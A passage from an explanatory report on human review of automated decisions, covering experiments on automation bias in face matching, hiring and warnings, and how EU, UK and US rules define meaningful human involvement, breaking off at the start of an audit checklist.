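Workload and divided attention are the most obvious causes. The joystick took up most of the students' attention, so an aid that usually announced events gave them a reason to look at the gauges less often. An officer beside a face recognition camera also has to watch the crowd, listen to the radio and talk to colleagues. However, the students with the aid reported just as much difficulty and effort as those without it, and followed the target no better. They had stopped checking some of the instruments, but the experimenters found no sign that this freed up any attention.

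People also learn to trust software that is usually right, such as the Metropolitan Police's face recognition system. But how much people say they trust software can be a poor guide to how they act. The students in Skitka's study underestimated the aid's reliability, at about 82% rather than 94%, yet still followed most of its wrong instructions. Persuading them that it was even less reliable might not have changed their behavior much.

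People who follow a wrong output may never have looked at the other evidence, or may have looked at it and given it too little weight. Skitka's group designed further studies to separate these explanations by showing the software's advice and the other information equally prominently. The difference matters because an employer can deal with a failure to look by making reviewers open the file, but that will not help if they read it and still think the software must be right.

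Reviewers may also accept a recommendation they suspect is wrong because rejecting it can bring extra work or blame. A Home Office caseworker has to write an explanation only if he rejects a recommendation. A police officer may worry more about blame. If she dismisses an alert and the man later attacks someone, an inquiry will find her name beside the decision, but her superiors will probably never hear about it if she stops an innocent man for ten minutes. Accepting the alert may therefore be sensible for her even when it's bad for the people she stops.

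Alberdi et al. (2009), who studied computer aids in health care, give similar reasons for arguing that the term "over-reliance" can misrepresent why people make these errors. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes. For example, training officers to be sceptical does not remove the risk of the inquiry they fear.

Adding a second reviewer may not help much either. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automated devices did not announce, and to follow wrong instructions from the devices. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but did not reduce the number of events they missed. This is discouraging for the British police, who are supposed to have two people review each retrospective face match, and for companies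 such as Uber, which required two specialists to agree before it closed a driver's account.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether making professional pilots answer for their decisions in a simulator improved their performance. The pilots who were made accountable did not do significantly better than the others. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Requiring employees to sign a form does not by itself make them feel accountable.

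The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing confirming signals that had never appeared. If police officers do the same, an officer who accepted a false match may sincerely tell an inquiry that she saw other evidence for it. A record of what she checked, written at the time, would be more reliable than her memory.

### When the reviewer cannot see the mistake

People accept false matches partly because of automation bias, but also because most people are bad at comparing photographs of strangers, and trying harder helps only to a point. White, Dunn and colleagues tested this in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), using real Australian passport photographs and an older version of software from Cognitec, which also supplies the UK's Police National Database. Passport staff use such software to check whether an applicant already holds a passport in another name.

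Participants saw an applicant's photograph above a list of the eight faces the software had rated most similar to it. They had to say which of the eight, if any, was the applicant. Half the lists included an earlier photograph of the applicant, often many years old. In the first experiment, 36 students gave the right answer for only 45% of adult applicants and 39% of children. The second experiment compared students and other members of the public with passport staff, all of whom had 18 seconds per list.

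| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport officers averaged eight years in the job and checked about 60 lists a day, but they did no better than members of the public. Officers with more years of service did no better than recent recruits. Half the lists did not include the applicant, so answering "not there" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the officers, but would have caught no frauds.

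The software makes the reviewer's job harder by finding lookalikes. In an older experiment that White and colleagues cite, people chose from ten faces that researchers had picked from a much smaller collection, and they made errors on about 30% of trials. The photographs in that experiment were taken minutes apart, so ageing explains part of the difference between the two studies. It cannot explain why people so often picked someone from a list that did not include the applicant. White and colleagues think this happened because software can search millions of faces for the most confusing ones. Kimberlee Williams's detectives faced such a list if, as seems likely, the woman in the bank was not in the database.

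The specialist examiners did better mainly because they picked the wrong person less often. When the applicant was on the list, they were as likely as the others to say that nobody matched. An innocent person on a list therefore benefits most from having a specialist examiner check it. The 69% figure is imprecise because there were only seven examiners, and the researchers could not tell whether training had made them better or people with a talent for faces had stayed in the job.

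Passport officers accept wrong matches even when they meet the person face to face. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues asked officers to compare people standing in front of them with photographs on identity cards. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. On a standard face matching test, they did no better than the general public. Some officers were very accurate, but their accuracy was unrelated to their experience or training.

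None of this requires a bias towards software, but *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* found that a wrong answer from the software makes matters worse. People in the study compared pairs of faces with labels indicating whether they matched. When the label gave no answer, people were right about 74% to 88% of matching pairs and 40% to 69% of non-matching pairs. They generally did worse when the label was wrong, so overruling a mistaken label is harder than judging the faces without one. A passport officer who misses an impostor because the machine has approved him might have caught him if the machine had given no result.

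Better staff selection may help more than longer experience. In the 2015 experiment, individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, so an agency that tested its reviewers could give the work to the best of them. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* describes such a test, based on the same task of searching a candidate list. Without a test, an agency will not know whether its matches are confirmed by one of its best reviewers or one of its worst. A reviewer who is poor at matching faces may be trying as hard as anyone, which affects whether it is fair to blame her.

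### Following biased advice about job applicants

A skilled reviewer could find the right answer in face matching, but there may be no right answer when a recruiter compares several good applicants, and the software's recommendation can decide who is chosen. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 experiment from the University of Washington and Indiana University, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people in the United States to choose applicants for interview.

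For each of four vacancies, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three. Four of the applicants were about equally well qualified. Two of these had names and club memberships that suggested they were White, and the other two had names and memberships that suggested they were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth applicant was clearly unsuitable, so choosing him showed that the participant was not paying attention. The researchers simulated the software's recommendations and varied how strongly these favoured one group.

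When the software made no recommendations, participants chose White and non-White applicants at similar rates. For well-paid jobs, the probability that they picked two White applicants and one non-White applicant was 49%. It rose to 90% when the software recommended only the White applicants, and fell to 9% when it recommended only the non-White applicants. When the software was moderately biased, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations.

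Participants who thought the recommendations were poor also followed them. When the software favoured non-White applicants for well-paid jobs, the probability that these participants would choose mostly White applicants fell by about 45 percentage points. Hiring experience made no clear difference, though few participants had much. People who first took a test of unconscious associations between race and status appeared to rely somewhat less on stereotypes, but no single comparison was statistically significant.

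The researchers discarded about a third of the 2,300 trials, partly because of an error in the recommendations some participants saw. They also dropped every trial in which someone picked the unsuitable applicant. In the remaining trials, participants had read the CVs at least well enough to reject him, so simple inattention can't explain why they followed the software.

Unlike Skitka's students, these participants had no accurate instrument that contradicted the software. All four serious applicants were good, so a participant who accepted a recommendation made no obvious mistake. The discrimination appears only when somebody counts the choices across many vacancies. A conscientious recruiter who reads every CV could miss it, as could a judge who reviews visa refusals one at a time. To find it, an employer needs statistics on who gets through as well as careful recruiters.

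### Advice that fits what people already think

People do not always defer to software. In experiments on public sector decisions, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. Civil servants did not simply defer to the algorithm either. But in one of the experiments, people were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

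Police officers also seem to accept recommendations selectively. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), found that officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. The researchers find this somewhat hopeful, because an officer who disagrees with a faulty recommendation may well reject it. But they also conclude that police cannot rely on fair software to correct officers' prejudices, since officers may ignore recommendations that conflict with those prejudices.

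A false match may get the least scrutiny when it points to someone who already looks suspicious. Kimberlee Williams had a record for writing bad cheques, which made it easy to believe she had used a forged one. If the software had named a retired judge, the detectives might have asked more questions about how the bank had identified him, even though the match would have been no weaker.

People may also be more likely to defer to software when its output is harsh. *AI blind spot*, from Monash Business School, describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers showed more than 1,300 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark. They told some teachers that a colleague had marked it and others that an AI system had. Teachers corrected marks that were too generous equally often in both cases. But when the mark was too harsh, they were much less likely to correct it if they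 thought it came from AI. One of the researchers, Rigissa Megalokonomou, suggests that people see strictness in a machine as a sign of competence.

If police officers and recruiters react in the same way, that is bad for the people they deal with, because alerts, high risk scores and low rankings are all harsh outputs. In the experiment, teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh mark from AI, yet an employer might well choose people with those traits to supervise its software.

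The result is hard to reconcile fully with the experiments in which people treated an algorithm and an expert alike. Marking a pupil's work is a different task from predicting a teacher's performance. The teachers in Greece were also comparing the AI system with an ordinary colleague, and they may have felt freer to change a colleague's mark than an expert's.

### What a warning can do

Many organisations warn staff that the software can be wrong, as police forces do when they describe a face match as intelligence rather than evidence. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants pretended to be doctors and decided whether tissue samples showed an invented disease, based on whether each sample had more dark cells or more light ones. An imaginary AI system advised them on 60 samples.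 It was right on 50 but always wrong on the other ten, which were all of one type. Participants then classified 25 more samples without it.

The first experiment used 175 students and varied only the description of the software. Students who read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong made mistakes on 13% of the samples where its recommendation was wrong. The rate was 20% among those who read that 80% were correct, and 29% among those who read neither figure. Although the two descriptions mean the same thing, only the one that mentioned errors produced a statistically significant improvement over saying nothing, and only in the second half of the assisted samples. A supplier who advertises software as "80% accurate" may therefore help buyers less than one who says it is wrong 20% of the time.

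In the second experiment, 198 people from an online panel did better after a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group that never received the software's advice. The results below concern the type of sample that the software always got wrong.

| Group | Mistakes while the software was on | Mistakes after it was switched off |
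|---|---|---|
| Had the software and a warning | 32% | 15% |
| Had the software but no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Never had the software | 4% | 6% |

This time the warning made almost no difference while people were using the software. Both assisted groups did far worse than people who had no help, although the task was easy and the mistakes were visible on the screen. More than four-fifths of each assisted group said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the advice, so seeing that a system makes mistakes is evidently not enough to stop people from following them.

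Some participants also kept making the software's mistakes after they stopped using it. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced this effect, because the unwarned group still differed significantly from the group that had never used the software, while the warned group did not. That is fairly weak evidence, since the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. If people do carry over the software's mistakes, an officer who has used a face recognition system for years may have absorbed its errors, and a colleague who asks him for an independent second opinion might get one partly shaped by the same system.

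### Following software too much and too little

The experiments so far mainly looked at what people do when software is wrong. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) also looked at cases where it was right, and found that people follow it too little. Online participants decided whether factual statements were true or false and earned money for accuracy. The software gave them an estimated probability that each statement was true. These estimates were calibrated, so about 90% of the statements rated 90% likely to be true were true.

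In the study, x is the software's estimate of the probability that a statement is true, and V(x) is the probability that a person who sees this estimate answers correctly. Someone who always followed the software would be right with a probability of x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. She would answer "true" to a statement rated at 95% and "false" to one rated at 5%, and would be right 95% of the time in both cases. When the software was confident, V(x) was clearly lower than this, so participants were losing accuracy by overruling good advice.

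They did this mostly because they were too confident in their own judgement, not because they distrusted the software. At least 7.7% of their wrong answers came from mistakes in combining its estimate with their own. They also made less effort when the software's confidence was high, as research on automation bias would predict, but this only slightly affected the quality of their judgements.

The same person can follow software both too much and too little. In an invented example, a reviewer receives 100 outputs, of which 95 are right, and overrules ten. Two of those ten were wrong and eight were right, so she makes 89 correct decisions, when accepting every output would have given her 95. She also accepts three of the five wrong outputs. A researcher who studies only the five wrong outputs will report that she relies on the software too much, while one who compares 89 with 95 will report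 that she relies on it too little.

Telling her to be more sceptical might therefore make her worse. The review needs to distinguish right outputs from wrong ones more reliably, which may require more information or a different reviewer. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, by contrast, people without the software were almost always right about the samples it got wrong, so more scepticism about those samples would only have helped. Whether scepticism helps depends on whether the person or the software is more accurate in the case at hand.

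Professionals can make the same mistake as the reviewer in the example. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges' bail decisions and also found that overruling an algorithm can lower accuracy. A judge may have relevant information that the algorithm lacks, such as that the defendant has just found a job. But she may also be swayed by his manner in court, which might have little to do with whether he will return for trial.

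The number of overrides is a poor measure of the quality of review. Staff who reject 10% of outputs may be careful or may be rejecting them on a whim, and staff who reject hardly any may have good software or may be lazy. To tell which, the agency would need to find out how often the rejected outputs were wrong. That is possible if the truth emerges later, as when a suspect's fingerprints clear him, but much harder if the output was a forecast and the agency's decision prevented anyone from testing it.

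Agarwal and colleagues propose letting software decide the cases where its confidence is high and leaving the rest to people. In their experiment this worked better than having people decide everything, and showing people the software's estimate in the uncertain cases added almost nothing. The proposal fits fact-checking better than policing. Similarity scores from face recognition software are not probabilities, so police lack the calibrated estimates the method requires. The experiment also treated false positives and false negatives as equally bad, whereas six months in jail is a much greater harm than a missed line of inquiry. For air passengers in the EU, the Court of Justice rules out the method because it does not allow police to act on an automated result alone.

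### What a reviewer changes at the camera

The example of 100,000 travellers shows how much depends on the reviewer. The software raised about 100 false alerts and nine true ones, and missed one wanted person. If the reviewer rejects 95% of the false alerts, five innocent people are stopped, compared with 50 if he rejects half. He may also reject true alerts, because wanted people can look different from their photographs.

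| Reviewer | Innocent people stopped | Wanted people stopped | Share of stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every alert | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| Rejects half the false alerts | 50 | 9 | 15% |
| Rejects 95% of the false alerts | 5 | 9 | 64% |
| Rejects 95% of the false alerts and a third of the true ones | 5 | 6 | 55% |

Even the mediocre reviewer in the second row spares 50 people a stop, though most of the people he stops are innocent. The stricter reviewer in the last row spares 95 but lets three wanted people go.

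The passport studies suggest that 95% is optimistic. Officers who compared a live person with a photograph accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. At that rate, there would be 14 wrongful stops in this example. The number could well be higher, because face recognition alerts pick out passers-by who resemble someone on the watchlist.

The calculation changes when false alerts are rare. The Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts in a year, ten of them false. A reviewer who rejected 95% of the false alerts and 2% of the true ones would prevent nine or ten wrongful stops but let about 41 wanted people go. Four out of five of her rejections would be mistakes, even though she is as good at spotting false alerts as the best reviewer in the table. Her sergeant might reasonably tell her to trust the system more, but she would then catch fewer false alerts.

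Whether it is worth missing about four wanted people to spare one innocent person depends on what the police want them for and what happens to the innocent person. Police might accept a few unnecessary conversations in the street to find someone wanted for a violent crime. They should be much less willing to accept unnecessary arrests to find people with unpaid fines. The experiments can't settle that choice. The people who run the system should make it, but if they give a reviewer no instructions, she will have to decide for herself in a few seconds.

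### How far the experiments carry over to police and border staff

Many of these findings come from people who do not review outputs for a living. The flight simulator experiment used students, as did the first of Vicente and Matute's three experiments. Their other two, and the experiment on CVs, used online panels. The fact-checkers were untrained people online. The studies of passport officers, pilots, police officers, civil servants and teachers tested people who do related work, but they too usually judged artificial cases.

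Professionals are less protected from error than one might expect. Passport officers matched faces no better than students, and pilots made the same kinds of error as students, so it would be unwise to dismiss the student results by assuming that trained officers must be better. The exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, because they depend heavily on the task. For instance, Vicente and Matute's software always failed on the same type of sample, while a real system's errors are usually more scattered and harder to learn.

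Some features of real work probably make reviewers perform worse than the experiments suggest. White and colleagues put a match in half of their candidate lists, but by one estimate only about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. They cite laboratory research in which people checking photo identity cards missed mismatches more often when mismatches were rare. An officer who sees one false alert in 200 might be similarly affected. Unlike students in a laboratory, officers can also face an inquiry if they reject a correct output, and can have a queue of travellers waiting.

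Other features of real cases should help people catch a wrong match. A detective has days to look at a match, compared with 18 seconds in the passport experiment. Specialist examiners benefit most from the extra time. A detective can also look for evidence other than the face, and a border officer can question the traveller, which participants could not do with a photograph. But these advantages help only if officers use them, and the detectives in Maryland did not.

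Agencies could measure how accurately their own reviewers work. White and colleagues suggest adding known matches to the lists that passport staff check in their daily work, to see how many they find. A police force could add known false matches in the same way and count how many its reviewers accept before anyone makes an arrest. The force could then compare its reviewers' error rate, measured with their usual software and workload, with what it tells courts and the public about human review.

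## What makes human review meaningful?

A police force could measure how many false matches its reviewers accept, but the law seldom requires it to. Legislators and courts have mostly asked whether somebody reviewed an output and could have changed the result. That is easier to establish than the reviewer's accuracy, and a reviewer who can't change the result can't correct anything. But the passport officers in White and colleagues' experiment could reject every face on a list and still got more than half the lists wrong.

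### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. A separate 2016 directive places a similar restriction on EU police forces.

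Because Article 22 applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated, organisations can place an employee between the software and the decision and say that the article no longer applies. Regulators have resisted this for years. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the UK regulator's warning that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they assessed its outputs. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber almost €825 million over automated decisions about its drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber said that its policies include human reviews and that it would appeal.

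Article 22 does not define how much a person has to do. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) adds that outsiders can rarely prove whether a person really made a decision.

### When the score is the decision

In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice considered whether a company that produces a score can itself be making the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. A bank refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

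The judges held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract with the person. The referring German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The judges also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The ruling puts the duties on the company that has the information.

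The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores job applicants, depending on how employers use the scores, though the judges considered only credit scores. An employer that rejects 490 of 500 low-scoring applicants and 200 of 500 high-scoring ones draws strongly on the score by any ordinary meaning of the words. One that rejects 300 of 500 low scorers and 250 of 500 high scorers probably does not. The court gave no percentage for the cases in between.

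Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment as covering cases where the score was decisive in practice, even if an employee had real power to decide differently. On that reading, giving a reviewer authority is not enough to take a decision outside Article 22. This protects applicants well, but it creates a difficulty for an employer with an accurate system, because careful reviewers would also agree with most of its scores.

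The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would list the situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The three exceptions would stay, but an organisation could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made it. An employer with 1,000 applications could then rely on the contract exception more easily, because it would not matter whether a recruiter had time to read them. The proposal does not define human involvement, so the argument about what a reviewer must do would continue for decisions outside the exceptions.

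### The British definition

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Parliament has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Under Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which have applied since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The need for meaningful involvement is now in the statute. Older ICO guidance defined a solely automated decision as one with no human involvement, and stated separately that a token gesture did not count.

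Parliament also made it easier to use solely automated decisions. The ICO, quoted by the law firm blog Inside Privacy, says the reform moves the rules "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A near-ban remains for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles do not apply to decisions made before February 2026. Employers now have less reason to pretend that a person made a decision, because admitting that software made it usually brings extra duties rather than a prohibition.

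The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft whose title abbreviates "automated decision-making", sets out five criteria for meaningful involvement. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
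- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer must meet these criteria in every case. If a manager checks 50 of 1,000 automated rejections, the other 950 remain solely automated, even if the 50 were chosen at random and were all correct. The check must also happen before the organisation applies the decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* uses "human intervention" only for a review that someone requests after an automated decision. An employer that offers such a review provides a safeguard, but its original decision is still automated. The organisation should also record what the reviewer did.

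The ICO wants organisations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Profiles are often complex, so a reviewer may be unable to explain or challenge them. The test for meaningful review is therefore stricter for a fraud score than for a simple count.

One of the ICO's examples shows a gap in its criteria. An electronic clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and the personnel manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. But if the clock runs ten minutes fast, it can record an employee as late who arrived on time, and the manager cannot discover the error by reviewing the data. She would have to ask the employee or check the clock, and the five criteria do not clearly require her to do either.

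Organisations tend to describe their own reviews favourably. According to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the new guidance's impact, 84% of organisations that use AI say they check its outputs, 67% report significant checking and only 2% report no oversight. The assessment also notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and infers that fully automated decisions are rare because people stay involved. But according to Inside Privacy's summary of the ICO's recruitment report, many employers described their tools this way even though there was often no meaningful human involvement.

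The draft guidance was apparently still not final in mid-November 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO had indicated that a final version would follow in the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, calls the guidance "forthcoming". The ICO is keeping the previous guidance available until the final version appears, though it predates the new law. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which Mondaq does not expect to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account, so it should carry more weight than the guidance.

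### The rules for British police

Police forces follow sections 50A to 50D of the Data Protection Act 2018, which also took full effect on 5 February 2026. These sections use the same definition of a solely automated decision but protect people only against adverse effects. An arrest is clearly serious enough to qualify, but a short conversation after a false alert may not be.

Face recognition counts as sensitive processing under the Act because it uses biometric data to identify people. Police may not make a significant decision based on such data without meaningful human involvement, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law requires or authorises the decision. An officer who arrests someone because a phone displays a match, without checking anything else, might break the rule even though he makes the arrest himself. An officer who first compares the photographs would have a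 much better defence, although he can easily repeat the software's mistake if the two people look alike.

The safeguards for automated decisions normally include telling the person and letting them object. Police can withhold these safeguards where necessary, for example to avoid harming an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This review may therefore take place without the suspect's knowledge and after police have acted on the output.

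The Act also lets a government minister make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful involvement in particular cases, if both Houses of Parliament approve them. A minister could require evidence other than a face comparison, or declare that a ten-second look is enough. The ICO wrote its five criteria for the UK GDPR and refers police to separate guidance, but the statutory wording is the same, so the criteria for police are unlikely to differ much.

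### What the AI Act requires

The GDPR restricts decisions that lack human involvement, while the EU's AI Act requires providers to build systems that people can oversee. Article 14 of the Act applies to high-risk systems, including many used in policing, border control and recruitment. The provider must design the system so that reviewers can understand its limits, interpret and override its outputs, and stop it. Under Article 14(4)(b), reviewers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first time EU law has named a cognitive bias.

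Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority" and to support them. It does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier object that this division of duties between provider and deployer does not match the causes of automation bias. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions, but the employer or police force decides how many cases a reviewer handles, who does the job and what happens to someone who overrules the software. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers must also enable reviewers to be aware of automation bias, so far as deployers control its causes. Their reading is plausible, but a court could reject it.

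Making people aware of automation bias may also not be enough. A provider might try to comply by displaying a warning that people tend to trust computers too much, but in the last of Vicente and Matute's experiments, such a warning made almost no difference while people were using the software. Laux and Ruschemeier interpret Article 14 as requiring measures that reduce automation bias, because oversight must be effective under the article.

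Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, such as face recognition cameras. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border agencies where lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate. A second reviewer helps more when the two make different mistakes. If each wrongly accepts 60% of close lookalikes, both will accept 36% of them when their mistakes are unrelated, but 60% when the same faces fool both.

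A breach of the duty to enable awareness would be hard to prove. A single wrong decision does not show automation bias, because a reviewer can make a mistake for many reasons. Laux and Ruschemeier think a court would have to rely mainly on expert witnesses, who could examine the working conditions and the time stamps of past decisions.

People sometimes disagree about the correct result. In one example from researchers, a provider promises that its hiring software will select every group at a rate at least 80% of the most successful group's. The software picks four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The employer's reviewer can see that this is below the target, but one more woman would have made the rates equal, and the provider's target is not the test under EU discrimination law. A reviewer who accepts the list may be biased towards the software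 or may have reasonably decided that the gap means little.

A provider can also classify some systems as not high-risk, for example if they only support a completed human assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier see this as a gap, because people may follow software that is only supposed to support them. The gap is probably small for systems that score applicants or suspects, since any listed system that profiles people stays high-risk under the Act.

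These duties do not yet bind employers or police. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force that July postponed them. They will now apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment and policing from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products such as machinery from 2 August 2028. Once they apply, an organisation that complies with them may still breach Article 22 of the GDPR, because the score may determine the result even when the reviewer has training, authority and a well-designed screen.

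### California's and Washington's tests

California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. These rules are separate from SB 947, the state's new law on dismissal. They cover larger companies that make significant decisions about people, including hiring, pay and dismissal. They apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The technology does not count as a replacement if a reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

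The reference to other information is useful because it means the reviewer has to look beyond the score. But a company that meets the three conditions is exempt from the rules on automated decisions. An earlier draft also covered software that substantially helped a person decide, but the regulator removed that part after businesses objected. Under the final version, a manager who properly considers a ranking may owe applicants nothing, even if it influenced him heavily. A European court that followed the *SCHUFA* ruling might call the same ranking an automated decision.

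US federal agencies are subject to Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It classifies AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. This applies whether or not a person oversees the decision, so adding a reviewer does not exempt an agency. The agency must test the system, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and ensure suitable human oversight. But the memorandum does not specify what a reviewer must do, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements for a particular use.

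| Rule | What it requires of the reviewer | What follows if the review is inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 GDPR, after *SCHUFA* | The result must not depend strongly on the score | The decision needs one of three exceptions |
| UK GDPR | Meaningful involvement in each decision | The organisation must provide safeguards |
| UK police rules | The same | Safeguards, or a later human review; stricter limits for biometric data |
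| EU AI Act | Competence, training, authority and support | The provider or deployer may face a fine, once the duties apply |
| California's privacy rules | Understanding, analysis and authority | The business must give notice and certain rights |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Oversight suitable for the use | The agency must fix the problem, obtain a waiver or stop |

None of these rules sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

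### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they assign people a task they mostly cannot do. In experiments, people often miss an algorithm's mistakes, and when they overrule it they are often wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out a similar irony in 1983, that companies install automation because it outperforms the operator and then ask the operator to check that it is working.

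Green's second step is to argue that promising human oversight can make a defective tool look acceptable before anyone uses it. Suppose an agency considers software that will produce 1,000 outputs a year, 200 of them wrong. Few ministers would approve it without human review. The agency promises that trained staff will review every output, and the minister assumes they will catch 95% of the errors, leaving ten. If staff actually catch 40%, 120 people suffer from a wrong output. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the employee who approved the output.

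Green opposes removing the reviewers, which in this example would leave all 200 errors uncorrected. He proposes that an agency must first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. The burden of proof would shift to the agency, which currently has to show only that it has assigned a reviewer.

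Green's claim about what people can do is too broad if applied to every task. The staff who check EU air passengers reject at least five out of six hits, so they do catch many errors. But agencies could cite such figures under his proposal, and the figures would be more persuasive than a promise. His argument is harder to rebut for face matching, where reviewers' own error rates are known to be high, and for predictions that nobody can check at the time.

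In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agrees that an agency must not use reviewers as an excuse for a poor system, but also lists four conditions under which oversight can be effective, taken from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a means of overriding the system, access to the relevant information, the freedom to use both, and intentions that fit the role. Review often fails because organisations do not provide these conditions, though they could.

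Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software compared welfare claimants' declared income with tax records and produced debt notices. Employees sent out many of these notices without proper review because managers wanted high volume. These two cases don't show what well-supported reviewers would have done.

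The EDPS also cites evidence that better conditions may not be enough. The European Commission's research centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow software designed to reduce bias than software that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. So a reviewer with time, training and full authority may still use them to do what her employer wants.

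Extra information can also mislead a reviewer. In a study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations with short, easy-to-understand explanations made the clinicians' choices less accurate. An explanation of how the software reached its answer may reassure a reviewer without giving them the evidence they need about whether the answer is right.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose a remedy that would need no new legislation. They want European standards bodies, which are writing technical standards for the AI Act, to make those standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with the evidence. If researchers found that warnings do not help, a company could no longer rely on a warning. They think the best standard might be to test each oversight arrangement by experiment, but they expect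 regulators to find this too expensive to require for every system, and a checklist that psychologists have approved would be cheaper.

This answers part of Green's objection, because a company would need evidence that its reviewers can do the job. It doesn't address his first question, whether the agency should use the tool at all. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that industry may influence the standards, and they warn that a company could overcorrect by encouraging reviewers to reject good outputs. The standards bodies have more time to include such a clause now that the high-risk duties have been postponed, but they are not required to include it.

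### Five checks on a review process

An organisation can turn the legal criteria into questions that an auditor could answer from its files.

| Check | What the organisation should be able to show | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | A source that does not depend on the output or the data behind it | The reviewer looked again at the same photograph or score |
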